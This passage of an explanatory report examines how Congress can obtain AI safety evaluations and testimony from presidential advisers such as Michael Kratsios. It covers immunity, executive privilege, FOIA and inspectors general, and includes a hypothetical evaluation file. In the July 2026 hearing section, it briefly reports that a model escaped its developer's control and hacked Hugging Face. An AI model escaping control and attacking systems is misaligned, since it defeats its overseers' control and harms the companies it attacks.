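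The panel ruled against the House again later that month, this time because no law gave the House a right to bring the suit. In October the full court threw out that ruling as well and scheduled another argument for February 2021. By then Joe Biden was president, and the two sides asked for time to negotiate.

Under the May deal, McGahn gave a private transcribed interview on 4 June 2021. The committee could ask him only about information that the public parts of Mueller's report attributed to him and events they showed him taking part in. Justice Department lawyers attended and could object. Because of the deal, the appeals court never decided whether the immunity exists, whether it outlasts the job, or whether the House can sue without a statute authorizing it. Rulings by trial judges like Bates and Jackson do not bind other judges.

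Miers's case had ended similarly. The appeals court put Bates's ruling on hold during the appeal, and in 2009, with Obama in office, Miers and Bush's political adviser Karl Rove gave private interviews under a settlement. In both disputes the House got its testimony about two years after the subpoena, and only after the other party had won the White House. An adviser subpoenaed in 2027 could reasonably hope to delay testifying until the next presidential term begins in January 2029.

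The protection might shrink once the president leaves office. In July 2022 Biden's Justice Department told a court that an adviser to a former president has only qualified immunity, which a committee can overcome by showing enough need. The case concerned Mark Meadows, the last chief of staff of Trump's first term, who did not want to testify to the January 6 committee. The department's position is hard to reconcile with the 2007 and 2019 opinions, which recognized no such exception. The present department can abandon that position, and a later one could readopt it.

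### Who came and who stayed away

OLC also cites history, saying that presidents have resisted sending senior advisers to testify for almost as long as they have had a large staff. *Presidential Advisers' Testimony Before Congressional Committees* (Relyea and Shampansky, 2004), a study for Congress's research service, lists advisers who appeared and advisers who refused from 1944 onward. The appearances outnumber the refusals several times over, but a large share of the appearances come from the Whitewater inquiries of the 1990s, when much of President Clinton's senior staff testified about a failed savings bank in Arkansas.

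The first adviser who flatly refused seems to have been John Steelman, an assistant to Truman. In 1948 a House subcommittee subpoenaed him twice about his conversations with the president during a strike. Steelman returned both subpoenas with a letter saying that Truman had told him not to appear. Henry Kissinger, as Nixon's national security adviser, declined an invitation from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in February 1972. The next year he also became secretary of state, and committees could then question him about the wars he had advised Nixon on.

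Presidential aides have sometimes refused to testify even when no sensitive advice was at stake. In 1979 Carter's aide Sarah Weddington declined to testify at a Senate hearing on "Women in the Coming Decade" because White House policy was that the president's personal aides did not testify. She offered to meet the senators informally.

The most revealing case is that of Tom Ridge, whom President George W. Bush made assistant to the president for homeland security after the attacks of September 2001. The job gave Ridge influence over many agencies and their budgets. The Senate Appropriations Committee asked him to testify in the spring of 2002, and he declined twice. The White House explained that he was an adviser whom the Senate had not confirmed. In April he held a closed, informal meeting with a House subcommittee that controlled White House funding. In June Bush proposed a Department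 of Homeland Security, which he needed Congress to create. Ridge then testified nine times in four weeks, before committees that dealt with subjects from agriculture to public works, although neither his post nor the Constitution had changed since the spring.

Advisers have also tended to appear when accused of wrongdoing. Sherman Adams, President Eisenhower's chief of staff, declined in 1955 to discuss an electric power contract, but he testified in 1958 about his dealings with a New England industrialist. OLC classifies such cases as "private affairs". Point of Order objected that the allegations against Adams, like those against Truman's aide Donald Dawson in 1951, were not private because they concerned misuse of office.

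OLC can explain every appearance as a favor from the president. The record is consistent with this, but also with the view that committees often stopped pressing for testimony because a fight would take too long, not because they accepted the immunity. Peter Flanigan appeared in 1972, a month after OLC had advised that he was immune, because senators held up a nomination. Presidents seem to send advisers when refusing would hurt them more than the testimony would, either because of a scandal or because they want a bill passed.

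Presidents have offered substitutes for testimony that vary in quality. Carter's White House gave the House a sworn statement from Aaron in 1980 and offered an interview or a deposition under oath, which might have been more useful than a public hearing. Kissinger preferred private talks with congressional leaders. According to the historian John Prados, quoted by Relyea and Shampansky, in some of those talks Congress received wrong information about key issues in the Vietnam peace agreement and the first arms control agreements with the Soviet Union. A committee that accepts an informal briefing on a dangerous AI model in place of testimony should at least insist on a transcript.

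### How the science adviser became a witness

The president's science adviser, like Kissinger, was once difficult for Congress to question. Eisenhower created the job of special assistant for science and technology in 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and gave it to James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Because Killian and his successors were White House aides, Congress could not count on questioning them about the fast-growing research program it was funding, and some members complained.

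Kennedy (1962), in *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan 2 of 1962*, proposed an Office of Science and Technology with a Senate-confirmed director. His main reason was that the National Science Foundation was supposed to evaluate other agencies' research programs but could not do this well because it ranked no higher than they did, while an office close to the president could. He also wrote that the change would "facilitate communication with the Congress". He did not mention testimony, but a committee could expect a Senate-confirmed director to appear before it.

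The plan took effect that June, and Jerome Wiesner, already Kennedy's special assistant, became director as well. Later advisers also held both jobs. Edward David, who served Nixon, testified about energy policy to a Senate committee in 1971 and about scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union to a House committee in June 1972, less than four months after Kissinger declined to appear.

Nixon abolished the office in 1973, after falling out with his scientific advisers. A reorganization plan had created it, so he could abolish it with another. Guyford Stever, the head of the National Science Foundation, took on the role of science adviser from outside the White House. Congress created OSTP by statute, so a president who wants to abolish it has to persuade Congress to repeal the law. Ford signed the act in May 1976, and Stever became OSTP's first director.

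### One person in two posts

The 1976 act makes the director a Senate-confirmed officer but does not cover the title of assistant to the president, which presidents give or withhold as they like. George W. Bush did not give it to his director, John Marburger. After Biden's first director, Eric Lander, resigned in February 2022, Biden split the work for several months between Alondra Nelson, who ran OSTP, and Francis Collins, the former head of the National Institutes of Health, who acted as science adviser to the president. Under OLC's theory, a committee could have summoned Nelson, while Collins might have been immune, even if they had attended the same meetings.

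An OSTP director meets most of OLC's description of an official who has to testify, because Congress created the office and the Senate confirms the appointment. The director fits the remaining part, carrying out federal statutes, less well because OSTP coordinates and advises more than it administers. A White House lawyer could therefore argue that the director is a presidential adviser with a statutory title. But directors have testified regularly for decades, and the argument would imply that Congress failed to achieve much of what it intended in 1976.

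No court has decided what happens when one person is both an assistant to the president and the director of OSTP. OLC wrote a memorandum on "dual-purpose presidential advisers" in 1977 and lists it among its endorsements of the immunity, so the White House could at least try to shield such a person from questions about the advisory role. It would be more natural for the director to appear and for the White House to object to individual questions. If Kratsios discussed a model's release with other agencies to coordinate policy, that looks like the director's work, while a private conversation with Trump about the same model looks more like the assistant's. A committee would be wise to address its subpoena to the director of OSTP and begin with the office's duties under the 1976 act, leaving the White House to explain which conversations he had as an assistant to the president.

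Whether an adviser's post requires Senate confirmation already affects who appears before Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered Kratsios and David Sacks to draft recommendations for a national AI law that would override state laws. Sacks, then the White House AI czar, held no Senate-confirmed post. Kratsios, not Sacks, went to the House the next month to take questions about the order.

### The Kratsios hearings

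Kratsios testified by invitation to a subcommittee of the House Science Committee on 14 January 2026 and to the full committee on 22 July, so neither hearing tested the immunity. He listed both of his titles on the front page of his written statement for July (Kratsios, 2026).

In January the president's science adviser spoke freely about policy to the subcommittee. According to the transcript Lima-Strong published, he said that NIST and CAISI had an important role in working out how to measure AI models. He also said that people put too much emphasis on evaluating "a small handful of frontier models" (the most advanced ones), because most businesses would use smaller models adapted to a particular task. A committee interested in safety evaluations would want to follow that up, since it suggests he thought the government was concentrating on the wrong models.

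Kratsios was vaguer when members wanted a commitment. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chairman of the subcommittee, asked whether Congress should write CAISI into law. Kratsios praised the center's change of focus from safety to standards but did not say yes or no. He also would not say what the national AI law should cover or when his recommendations would be ready, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). When a Democrat asked why NIST had fired 400 people, Kratsios said he was not familiar with the particular firings and did not want to speak for the commerce secretary.

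Kratsios's silence about Grok was partly due to how Zoe Lofgren questioned him. She asked about half a dozen questions in a row, including whether he had taken steps to stop agencies using Grok, whether he had briefed Trump and whether he had contacted the Justice Department. Kratsios gave one long reply, referring her to a White House memo on how agencies should use AI and mentioning a law against intimate deepfakes. He did not answer the question about Trump, and Lofgren did not repeat it. It was the only question that dealt directly with his role as a presidential adviser, and he avoided it without claiming privilege or immunity. If she had asked it alone, he would have had to answer, refuse or give a reason.

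Testing had become a more urgent subject by July. The day before the hearing, OpenAI disclosed that it had lost control of a model, which then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Obernolte, the chairman, asked whether CAISI had enough resources. Kratsios answered directly that it "can certainly benefit from more", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He explained that the government struggles to hire testers who could earn far more in industry. Obernolte broadly agreed. His own bill would give the center $20 million a year, though he thought it would eventually need about $100 million.

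The committee got much less from Kratsios about money at the National Science Foundation. Lofgren asked where nearly $1 billion that the foundation was taking back from its research divisions had gone, and whether any of it was in the $5 billion for AI in science that the White House had announced that morning. Kratsios said he was not familiar with the details and referred her to the foundation. His written statement named the foundation among the agencies contributing to the $5 billion, and Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that he told the committee some of the money would come from there. He evidently knew something about where the $5 billion was coming from, though it may not have included the money Lofgren asked about.

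George Whitesides, a California Democrat, then pressed Kratsios on whether OSTP staff had a say in individual grants. Kratsios said he was not personally involved. When Whitesides pointed out that this was a different question, Kratsios said he was not aware of anyone at OSTP who was. After Whitesides reminded him that lying to Congress is a felony, Kratsios said that nobody there took part in decisions on individual grants. Asked about groups of grants, he said he did not know what that meant. Whitesides later told FedScoop that a very reliable source had said grants had gone to OSTP for approval.

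The exchange shows what a hearing can do. In about a minute, Whitesides got Kratsios to go from a statement about one man's involvement to a flat denial on behalf of a whole office, which someone can later check against emails. He also found where Kratsios stopped giving definite answers.

Two days after the hearing, *Nature* reported that $300 million was moving from the foundation's mathematics and physical sciences budget to an OSTP-led program called Grand Research Challenges. In a letter on 6 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) told Kratsios they found it incomprehensible that he had not known about the transfer at the hearing, especially as he had spoken in the same answer about the need to tackle "grand challenges". They asked for a briefing by 14 August and acknowledged that, as the minority, they could not compel him to be more forthcoming at a hearing. From January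 they will be able to make him come back, but he could still say he is not familiar with the details.

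## What an adviser who appears may decline to say

A witness who wants to withhold information needs a reason, and witnesses tend to offer more reasons than the law accepts. According to Relyea and Shampansky, a committee investigating within its jurisdiction has a right to information held by the executive branch, unless the executive has a valid constitutional privilege or Congress has limited its own right by statute. An AI adviser might say that the information is classified, that it is a company's secret, or that it is advice to the president or an opinion given inside an agency before a decision.

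White House lawyers often use "executive privilege" to cover several separate privileges. Garvey (2022), in *Executive Privilege and Presidential Communications*, a Congressional Research Service study, described how these privileges differ in origin and strength, and noted that the executive tends to merge them when it replies to Congress, while committees distinguish them. Merging them makes a weak claim look as strong as any other, so a committee should begin by asking which privilege the witness means.

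### Advice to the president

The Supreme Court first recognized the presidential communications privilege in *United States v. Nixon* (1974). The Watergate special prosecutor had subpoenaed recordings of President Nixon's conversations for a criminal trial. Nixon's lawyers argued that the privilege was absolute and that courts could not review it. The justices unanimously rejected both arguments, though they agreed that a president needs frank advice and that people who expect publicity may hold back. They therefore presumed such conversations to be privileged, but let a party obtain them by showing a specific need. The prosecutor had shown one, because a trial cannot be fair if relevant evidence is missing. In a footnote, the justices said they were not deciding how the privilege applies to a demand from Congress. Garvey found that as of 2022 the Court had never decided that question.

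The only appeals court ruling on a sitting president's claim against Congress came two months before that decision, in *Senate Select Committee on Presidential Campaign Activities v. Nixon* (1974). The Senate's Watergate committee had sued for recordings of five conversations between Nixon and his former counsel, John Dean. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the committee had to show that the tapes were "demonstrably critical to the responsible fulfillment of the Committee's functions" and had failed to do so. The House Judiciary Committee, which was considering impeachment, already had copies, and Nixon had published edited transcripts. The senators wanted to hear the tone of voice and the passages marked inaudible, but they could not name a legislative decision that depended on them. The court added that legislators, unlike a grand jury, seldom need an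 exact reconstruction of past events, because they mostly have to predict the effects of new laws.

That last point could hurt a committee investigating an AI decision. Congress can arguably decide whether the government should test every advanced model before release without knowing what an aide told Trump on a particular morning. The committee's best reply is to tie its question to a bill, such as one that would let CAISSI block a release. That bill addresses the problem if the president read the testers' warning and overruled it, but if an aide never passed the warning on, Congress may only need to require that the president receive it. The committee could also point out that the 1974 ruling relied on the "peculiar circumstances" of a second inquiry that already had the tapes.

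Neither decision settled how far from the president the privilege extends. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Claims of Executive Privilege*, the Supreme Court left open whether the president must have seen a document and whether the privilege covers agency staff. The U.S. Court of Appeals in Washington addressed both questions in In re Sealed Case (1997), often called the Espy case. A prosecutor investigating Mike Espy, President Clinton's former agriculture secretary, wanted the papers behind a White House report on him, and Clinton had seen none of those papers.

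The judges extended the privilege to what close White House advisers write, or request and receive, while preparing advice for the president. It also covers members of their staff with broad and significant responsibility for the advice, but not staff in agencies outside the White House. The judges acknowledged strong arguments for protecting only communications with the president, but reasoned that good advisers gather facts and compare options long before anything reaches the president.

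The Justice Department tried to get around that limit in *Judicial Watch, Inc. v. Department of Justice* (2004). It withheld 4,341 pages about Clinton's pardons from a watchdog group, arguing that the staff who wrote them existed only to help the president use a power that nobody else has. The D.C. Circuit held that the privilege covered only documents that the president or close White House advisers had "solicited and received". CAISI's evaluators have an even weaker claim to the privilege than the pardon staff, because testing AI models is not a power that belongs to the president alone. But a White House aide can bring an evaluator's memo under the privilege by asking for it, which is easier if the evaluators report to the White House.

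The presidential communications privilege covers the whole document, including its facts, and it can cover papers written after the decision. The Espy court reasoned that the facts an adviser requests can reveal what the president is considering. If an aide asks CAISSI whether a model could shut down a power grid, for example, the question itself is informative. Test scores are therefore better sought from CAISSI, which has the originals, than from the aide's memo. Under the reasoning in Judicial Watch, sending a copy to the White House should not make the originals presidential communications.

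The Espy court also considered advisers who, like Michael Kratsios, have two jobs. The government must prove that such a person was advising the president in the particular conversation it wants to protect. To overcome the privilege, the other side must show that the material probably contains important evidence and that it could not get this evidence elsewhere with reasonable effort. An allegation of misconduct is not enough by itself. The judges said they were not deciding what Congress could obtain, but their test is a sensible guide for a committee. A committee should therefore ask the agency first and record each refusal.

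### Opinions inside an agency

Most people who test AI models for the government, or advise a cabinet secretary about them, can rely only on the deliberative process privilege. It protects material that is both predecisional (prepared to help with a decision not yet made) and deliberative (containing opinions, recommendations or a weighing of options). A tester's email arguing for a delay qualifies, but a letter telling the company why the department has blocked its model does not, because it explains a decision already made. The government must still disclose the facts in a protected document unless doing so would also reveal the opinions.

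When someone challenges the privilege in court, the judge weighs factors such as how relevant the evidence is, whether it is available elsewhere, and whether disclosure would make staff timid. The privilege disappears if there is reason to believe officials behaved improperly. If a tester says a superior ordered a change to a score, for example, the agency's emails about the score would lose this protection, but a White House adviser's emails about it could still be covered by a different privilege.

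The privilege's weight against Congress is less clear. It comes mainly from common law, the rules developed by judges, and committees usually consider themselves free to disregard common-law privileges. The executive counts it as part of the president's constitutional privilege. The Obama administration used it in 2012 to withhold documents about Operation Fast and Furious, a bungled investigation of gun trafficking. In 2016 a trial judge accepted that the privilege could be partly constitutional but ordered disclosure, because the Justice Department had already published an inspector general's report on the same events, leaving little confidentiality to protect.

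### Whether a test score is a fact

Facts and opinions are harder to separate in a safety evaluation than in most documents. If a model breaks into seven of ten practice networks, the score is a fact, but someone chose the networks and decided how many break-ins would make the model count as dangerous. An official could argue that disclosing the score would reveal those choices and therefore the testers' reasoning.

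The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a similar argument about OMEGA, a computer program that forecasts how carmakers will respond to emissions standards. An environmental group asked for the full program, and the EPA withheld its core. A trial judge sided with the EPA, partly because disclosure could reveal the agency's views on how to analyze the data, according to the Justice Department's summary of *Nat. Res. Def. Council v. EPA* (2019). The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2020). It found that any subjective views were in the program's input files, not in the core. By analogy, the software that runs an AI test should be easier to obtain than a draft list of the test's tasks, though the analogy is imperfect because the tasks make up most of an AI test.

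The Commerce Department, CAISSI's parent, has fought in court to withhold its own figures. It calculated adjusted population figures for the 1990 census to correct for people the count had missed, then decided not to use them. When California's legislature asked for the figures, the department called them deliberative. It lost in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, in *Assembly of California v. United States Department of Commerce* (1992). But the appeals court in Atlanta ruled for the department the same year in a similar case from Florida. The department also rejected adjusted figures for the 2000 census, and argued that its better methods made the new case different. It lost again in the Ninth Circuit, and members of the House won a similar case before a trial judge, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Census Bureau must release count it rejected*.

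An adjusted population figure depends on far more statistical judgement than a count of break-ins, so if the adjusted figure is a fact, the count surely is too. The Florida ruling leaves some doubt, but not knowing how to separate fact from judgement is a weak excuse for withholding a table of scores.

But selecting facts can be a form of advice. In Montrose Chemical Corp. v. Train (1974), the D.C. Circuit protected EPA staff's summaries of a long hearing on the pesticide DDT, because deciding what to include was part of advising the agency's head. A two-page digest of scores for the commerce secretary might get the same protection even if the full results did not, so a committee should ask for the full results.

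A witness should normally have to say which tests the agency ran, with what settings, and what threshold it applied, since these are facts. The privilege may cover why the testers preferred one test to another, because that is a matter of judgement. If the agency had already adopted a threshold as policy, the threshold is no longer part of a deliberation. If someone changed it after seeing the results, the date of the change and the old and new thresholds are facts, and the change might be evidence of misconduct.

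### Classified results

Classification mostly affects where a witness can answer and who may listen. Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but their staff do. House members must take a secrecy oath before they see classified material, and the executive branch expects any member to have a reason for seeing it. A committee can vote to close a hearing and question the witness in a secure room. The most sensitive intelligence usually goes only to the two intelligence committees, and the president can limit notice of some covert operations to eight congressional leaders.

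A witness who cannot discuss a result in public should offer to discuss it in private. The National Security Act requires the executive to keep the intelligence committees informed, and it does not let agencies withhold information from them on the ground that sharing it would be an unauthorized disclosure. A witness who still refuses in a closed session is claiming that the president may keep the secret from Congress altogether. Judges would be reluctant to reject that claim. In the Nixon case, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that courts had shown presidents "the utmost deference" on military and diplomatic secrets.

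Classification can also keep a subject from the committee that knows most about it. An agency might brief the House Intelligence Committee on a classified cyber test, but not the Science Committee, and consider that sufficient. Members who attend a closed briefing have trouble using what they learn. They could reveal it in Congress without being prosecuted, as Senator Mike Gravel did in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. But their own chamber can punish them. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, forbids classifying information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment, but a committee that has not seen the information can hardly tell whether officials have done so.

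### Company secrets

Evaluators may learn how a company built its model, how its safeguards work and how to defeat them. The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose confidential business information unless the law authorizes it. An evaluator who volunteers such details at a public hearing risks up to a year in prison and the loss of their job.

The act does not mention Congress. Committees maintain that a valid demand from them supplies the authorization, and the courts have been sympathetic. In Ashland Oil v. FTC (1976), Ashland tried to stop the Federal Trade Commission from giving the company's estimates of natural gas reserves to a House subcommittee. The D.C. Circuit allowed the transfer, because giving information to Congress is different from publishing it, and courts presume that committees will handle it responsibly. A cautious evaluator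 should still ask for a written demand, preferably a subpoena, before saying anything about a model's design.

Companies also let the government test unreleased models under voluntary agreements. A promise of confidentiality in such an agreement binds the agency but cannot take away Congress's power to subpoena. Shaub (2019), in *Executive Privilege and Compelled Testimony of Presidential Advisers*, noted that most confidentiality contracts allow disclosure in response to a subpoena anyway. But the government can also use a contract to try to block a subpoena. When a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T's records of national security wiretaps in 1976, the Justice Department sued the company to stop it from complying, relying on a nondisclosure clause. Shaub knew of no other such suit, but the government could try the same with an outside testing company, especially now that Trump has ordered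 contractors to withhold what the White House considers privileged.

The companies' strongest argument is that Congress can publish what it receives, and a company that sees its designs in a committee report may refuse to let CAISI test its next model. That is a good reason to black out design details, but not to withhold the test results.

### An invented evaluation file

Suppose CAISSI tests a model called Larch in early 2027, its developer releases it a week later, and a House committee asks for the file. Larch and everything in the file are hypothetical.

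| Item | Ground for withholding it | Strength against a committee | Usual compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores showing that Larch broke into seven of ten practice networks | Deliberative process, if the agency says the scores reveal its judgement | Weak | Hand over the scores and black out the attack steps |
| The testers' opinion that the company should not release Larch | Deliberative process | Moderate, and very weak if there is evidence of misconduct | Let committee staff read it without copying it, or interview a senior tester |
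| A memo about Larch that a White House aide requested for the president | Presidential communications | Strong | Give the date and recipients, and perhaps a spoken summary |
| A classified test in which Larch attacked power grid software | Classification | Strong in public, much weaker in a closed session of the right committee | Closed session, with an unclassified summary for other members |
| The design of Larch's safeguards | Trade Secrets Act and the testing agreement | Weak against a subpoena | Black out the details, or show them in a reading room |

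The committee should start with the scores and logs, which are the hardest to withhold. It could then ask the testers what they think of the results now. That differs slightly from asking what they advised before the release, though agency lawyers would probably object that the answer would reveal that advice. The committee may never see the memo, but the memo's date would show whether the aide had the warning before Larch went on sale.

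The White House could show the committee part of the file without giving up its claim to the rest. In the Espy case, it had sent Espy's lawyer the typed text of one document. The court held that it had waived privilege for that text but could still claim it for the handwritten notes on its own copy. According to Shaub, the executive also believes that it preserves the privilege when it lets members read a document but not keep a copy, and it argues that partial disclosure strengthens its position because a committee with a summary has less need of the original. A committee that accepts a summary of the Larch memo should state in writing that it still wants the memo.

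### Declining without making a claim

Officials often refuse to answer without claiming any privilege. In June 2017 the Senate Intelligence Committee asked Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, whether he and Trump had discussed the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election, and what they had said. Coats declined to answer. When Senator Angus King asked for his legal basis, Coats conceded that he was not sure he had one. A week later, Attorney General Jeff Sessions refused to describe his own talks with Trump. Sessions said Trump had not claimed privilege, but that he was protecting the president's right to claim it later.

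This habit goes back to a 1982 memo in which President Reagan said that agencies could claim executive privilege only with the president's specific approval. An agency that thought privilege might apply was to ask Congress to wait while the president decided, and to make clear that the request was not itself a claim. Waiting makes sense when a question is a surprise, because the privilege belongs to the president and an official cannot take back an answer, but it makes much less sense when the committee announced the subject weeks earlier.

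The delay can last a long time. The Justice Department has held since 1989 that the president need not claim privilege until Congress issues a subpoena. Shaub, formerly of the department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote that the executive generally does not decide whether to claim privilege until a committee has scheduled a contempt vote. Until then, the witness does not answer, and the president avoids the political consequences of a formal claim.

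Sara Taylor, a former aide to President George W. Bush, took a more orthodox approach when she appeared before a Senate committee in 2007. Bush had already formally claimed privilege over information about the firing of US attorneys. Taylor answered some questions and declined others, citing his claim. The senators could at least see what she was withholding and on whose authority.

A committee that gets an answer like Coats's can ask whether the president has claimed privilege, who told the witness not to answer, and when the president will decide. It can also ask about the surrounding facts, such as whether and when a conversation took place and who else was there. If the witness is under subpoena, the chair should formally overrule the objection and order an answer. In Quinn v. United States (1955), the Supreme Court reversed a contempt conviction because the committee had never clearly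 told the witness that it rejected his objection.

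## Ways to obtain an assessment without questioning the adviser

A committee that cannot get answers from a witness can seek the documents the witness will not discuss, and sometimes a reporter, a nonprofit or a rival company can too.

### Freedom of Information requests

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason. The agency has 20 working days to respond, or 30 in unusual circumstances, and the requester can sue if it misses the deadline. The act covers CAISI as part of the Commerce Department. It also covers OSTP, since an appeals court treated OSTP's predecessor as an agency in *Soucie v. David* (1971). It does not cover the files of the president's closest aides, such as the chief of staff.

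Exemption 5 lets an agency withhold internal documents that it could also withhold from an opponent in a lawsuit, including those covered by the deliberative process and presidential communications privileges. Congress narrowed the exemption in 2016. To withhold a document, an agency must now reasonably foresee that releasing it would harm an interest the exemption protects, and it cannot claim the deliberative process privilege for a document that was at least 25 years old when someone requested it. A tester's opinion written in 2026 could therefore stay secret until 2051, too late to inform decisions about the model. The 25-year limit does not apply to presidential communications.

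Exemption 4 protects confidential business information that an agency obtained from outside the government. It applies more clearly to a developer's account of its safeguards than to scores CAISSI's own testers produced. But if CAISSI tested the model under a cooperative research agreement, a separate law lets it keep commercially sensitive results secret for up to five years.

FOIA also states that it does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. An agency that cites Exemption 5 to a committee has therefore given no legal reason for withholding, and the committee should ask which privilege it is claiming. The Justice Department applies this rule only to the two chambers and to committees acting through their chairs, so until January the Democrats have to make requests on the same terms as the public.

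A lawsuit over the government's rules for reviewing AI models shows how little FOIA can yield when the White House resists. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary framework that would give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests and consulting several other officials, including the assistant to the president for science and technology. Kratsios is consulted under that White House title rather than his Senate-confirmed one, which could help him resist questions about his part in the process.

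The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework and its legal basis on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It complained that officials had described the framework only in general terms (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A White House spokesperson replied that some of the material might be unclassified but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (quoted in TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). But FOIA requires an agency to release an unclassified record on request unless an exemption applies.

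On 30 October the government told the group that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the government refused despite an agreement it had made with the group in September. The government cited national security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, business confidentiality and Exemption 5.

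Some of these grounds look weak when applied to the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that Trump's order classifies the tests and the threshold for covered models but not the framework. Officials may have classified it separately, and judges seldom question such decisions. But the deliberative process privilege does not normally protect a policy the government has adopted. The presidential communications privilege might protect the framework, though in 2013 a trial judge ordered the release of a foreign aid directive signed by President Obama, partly because officials had circulated it widely. Bot Mutiny has found no ruling on the government's grounds.

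The refusal came with an index of the records. FOIA plaintiffs can usually obtain such an index. This one lists the framework's title and date, so a committee can now subpoena it by name. The index also shows that the only record the government cites on the framework's legal authority is a draft executive order from May, and that 28 of the 30 records are messages telling AI labs which "trusted partners" may use a model early.

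Protect Democracy got the index 12 weeks after its request, which is fast. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reported that the government's FOIA backlog reached a record in fiscal 2025 and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to handle a simple request.

### PCAST's report on AI risks

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups that advise the president or an agency and have at least one member who is not a regular government employee. Such groups, including PCAST, must announce their meetings, normally hold them in public, keep minutes and let people inspect their papers.

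At its first meeting, in October, the Super Intelligence Force agreed to commission a PCAST report on risks including cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The Federal Advisory Committee Act should let outsiders see much of the material that goes into the report. OLC concluded in 1988 that the act also opens a committee's drafts and working papers to the public, and that Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act does not generally protect them. But if CAISSI gives PCAST a privileged evaluation, the evaluation can stay privileged.

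PCAST can close a meeting to discuss classified information or trade secrets. Federal rules also let working groups meet privately if they report to the full council and not directly to the president. Earlier councils wrote many of their reports in such groups, so the public may see only a nearly finished draft. By then members may have settled the hard questions, such as how much weight to give an evaluation that embarrasses a company represented on the council.

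Once PCAST submits a public report, the president has a year to tell Congress what he proposes to do about its recommendations or why he proposes to do nothing. Few other laws require a president to respond to scientific advice. The duty applies only to public reports, so the White House has some reason to ask for confidential ones.

The Super Intelligence Force is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities, within 120 days, but its work will be harder to see. Groups made up entirely of full-time officials are exempt from the act. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* listed David Sacks, now co-chair of PCAST, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as external participants. But in a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, the D.C. Circuit held that outsiders do not count as members unless they have a vote or a veto.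 The White House could therefore include Sacks and Rice without a vote or veto and keep the meetings private. The act also lets the Director of National Intelligence exempt a committee that his office sets up or uses if he decides that national security prevents compliance, so Clayton could try to exempt the task force himself.

### Auditors and inspectors general

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. Committee chairs and senior minority members can request a review, so the Democrats could ask for one while in the minority. GAO staff read agency files, interview employees and normally publish their findings, often a year or more after the request. They would be well suited to finding out whether CAISI's evaluations usually arrived before the decisions they were supposed to inform, which one hearing is unlikely to settle.

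If an agency refuses to hand over records, GAO's head, the comptroller general, can sue. But the president or the White House budget director can block the suit by certifying that FOIA Exemption 5 covers the records and that disclosure would substantially impair the government's work. An agency has no ground for using Exemption 5 to refuse records to a congressional committee, even though the exemption can keep them from GAO auditors working for that committee.

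GAO may also be unable to get records by suing. In 2002 it sued Vice President Cheney for his energy task force's records, but Judge John Bates dismissed the case because the comptroller general had not suffered the kind of injury required to sue. A 2017 law confirmed that GAO has the right to sue for records, but courts could still dismiss a suit for the same reason.

Inspectors general investigate from inside the departments. The Commerce Department's inspector general has a legal right to the department's records, including privileged ones, and can investigate a complaint that someone altered an evaluation. If the inspector general reports an especially serious problem to the commerce secretary, the secretary must send the report to Congress within seven days.

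The inspector general has handled a similar dispute before. In 2019 President Trump said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and government forecasters in Birmingham said it did not. Their parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which is part of the Commerce Department, criticized the forecasters in an unsigned statement. The inspector general traced the statement through the department's leadership to a White House request, and published the findings ten months later after complaining that the department was delaying them with vague claims of privilege.

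No inspector general covers the White House, so the Commerce Department's inspector general could follow an evaluation only until the evaluation left the department. Inspectors general also have less job security than they did. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A judge later found that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice, but did not reinstate them.

### Reports required by law

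Congress can also require an agency to report to it. CAISI published evaluations voluntarily, and by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why it had stopped, according to the Associated Press. A law could require CAISI to send the science committees every evaluation within, say, 30 days, along with the logs and the testers' written judgement. This would be much better than a subpoena, because the committees would see evaluations they did not know to ask for.

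Such a law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto, so its supporters would probably attach it to a spending or defense bill. Presidents often sign reporting requirements while declaring that they will withhold privileged information, and agencies often report late.

A 1928 law already helps members of the minority. Any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five of the Senate's equivalent committee, can require an agency to give them information on matters within the committee's jurisdiction. Democrats used it in 2017 to ask about the lease on Trump's Washington hotel, and sued when the agency refused. The D.C. Circuit let the suit proceed, but the members dropped it in 2023 before the Supreme Court heard it, and the justices vacated the appeals court's ruling. From January the law will mainly help Republicans.

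### Evaluators who go to Congress themselves

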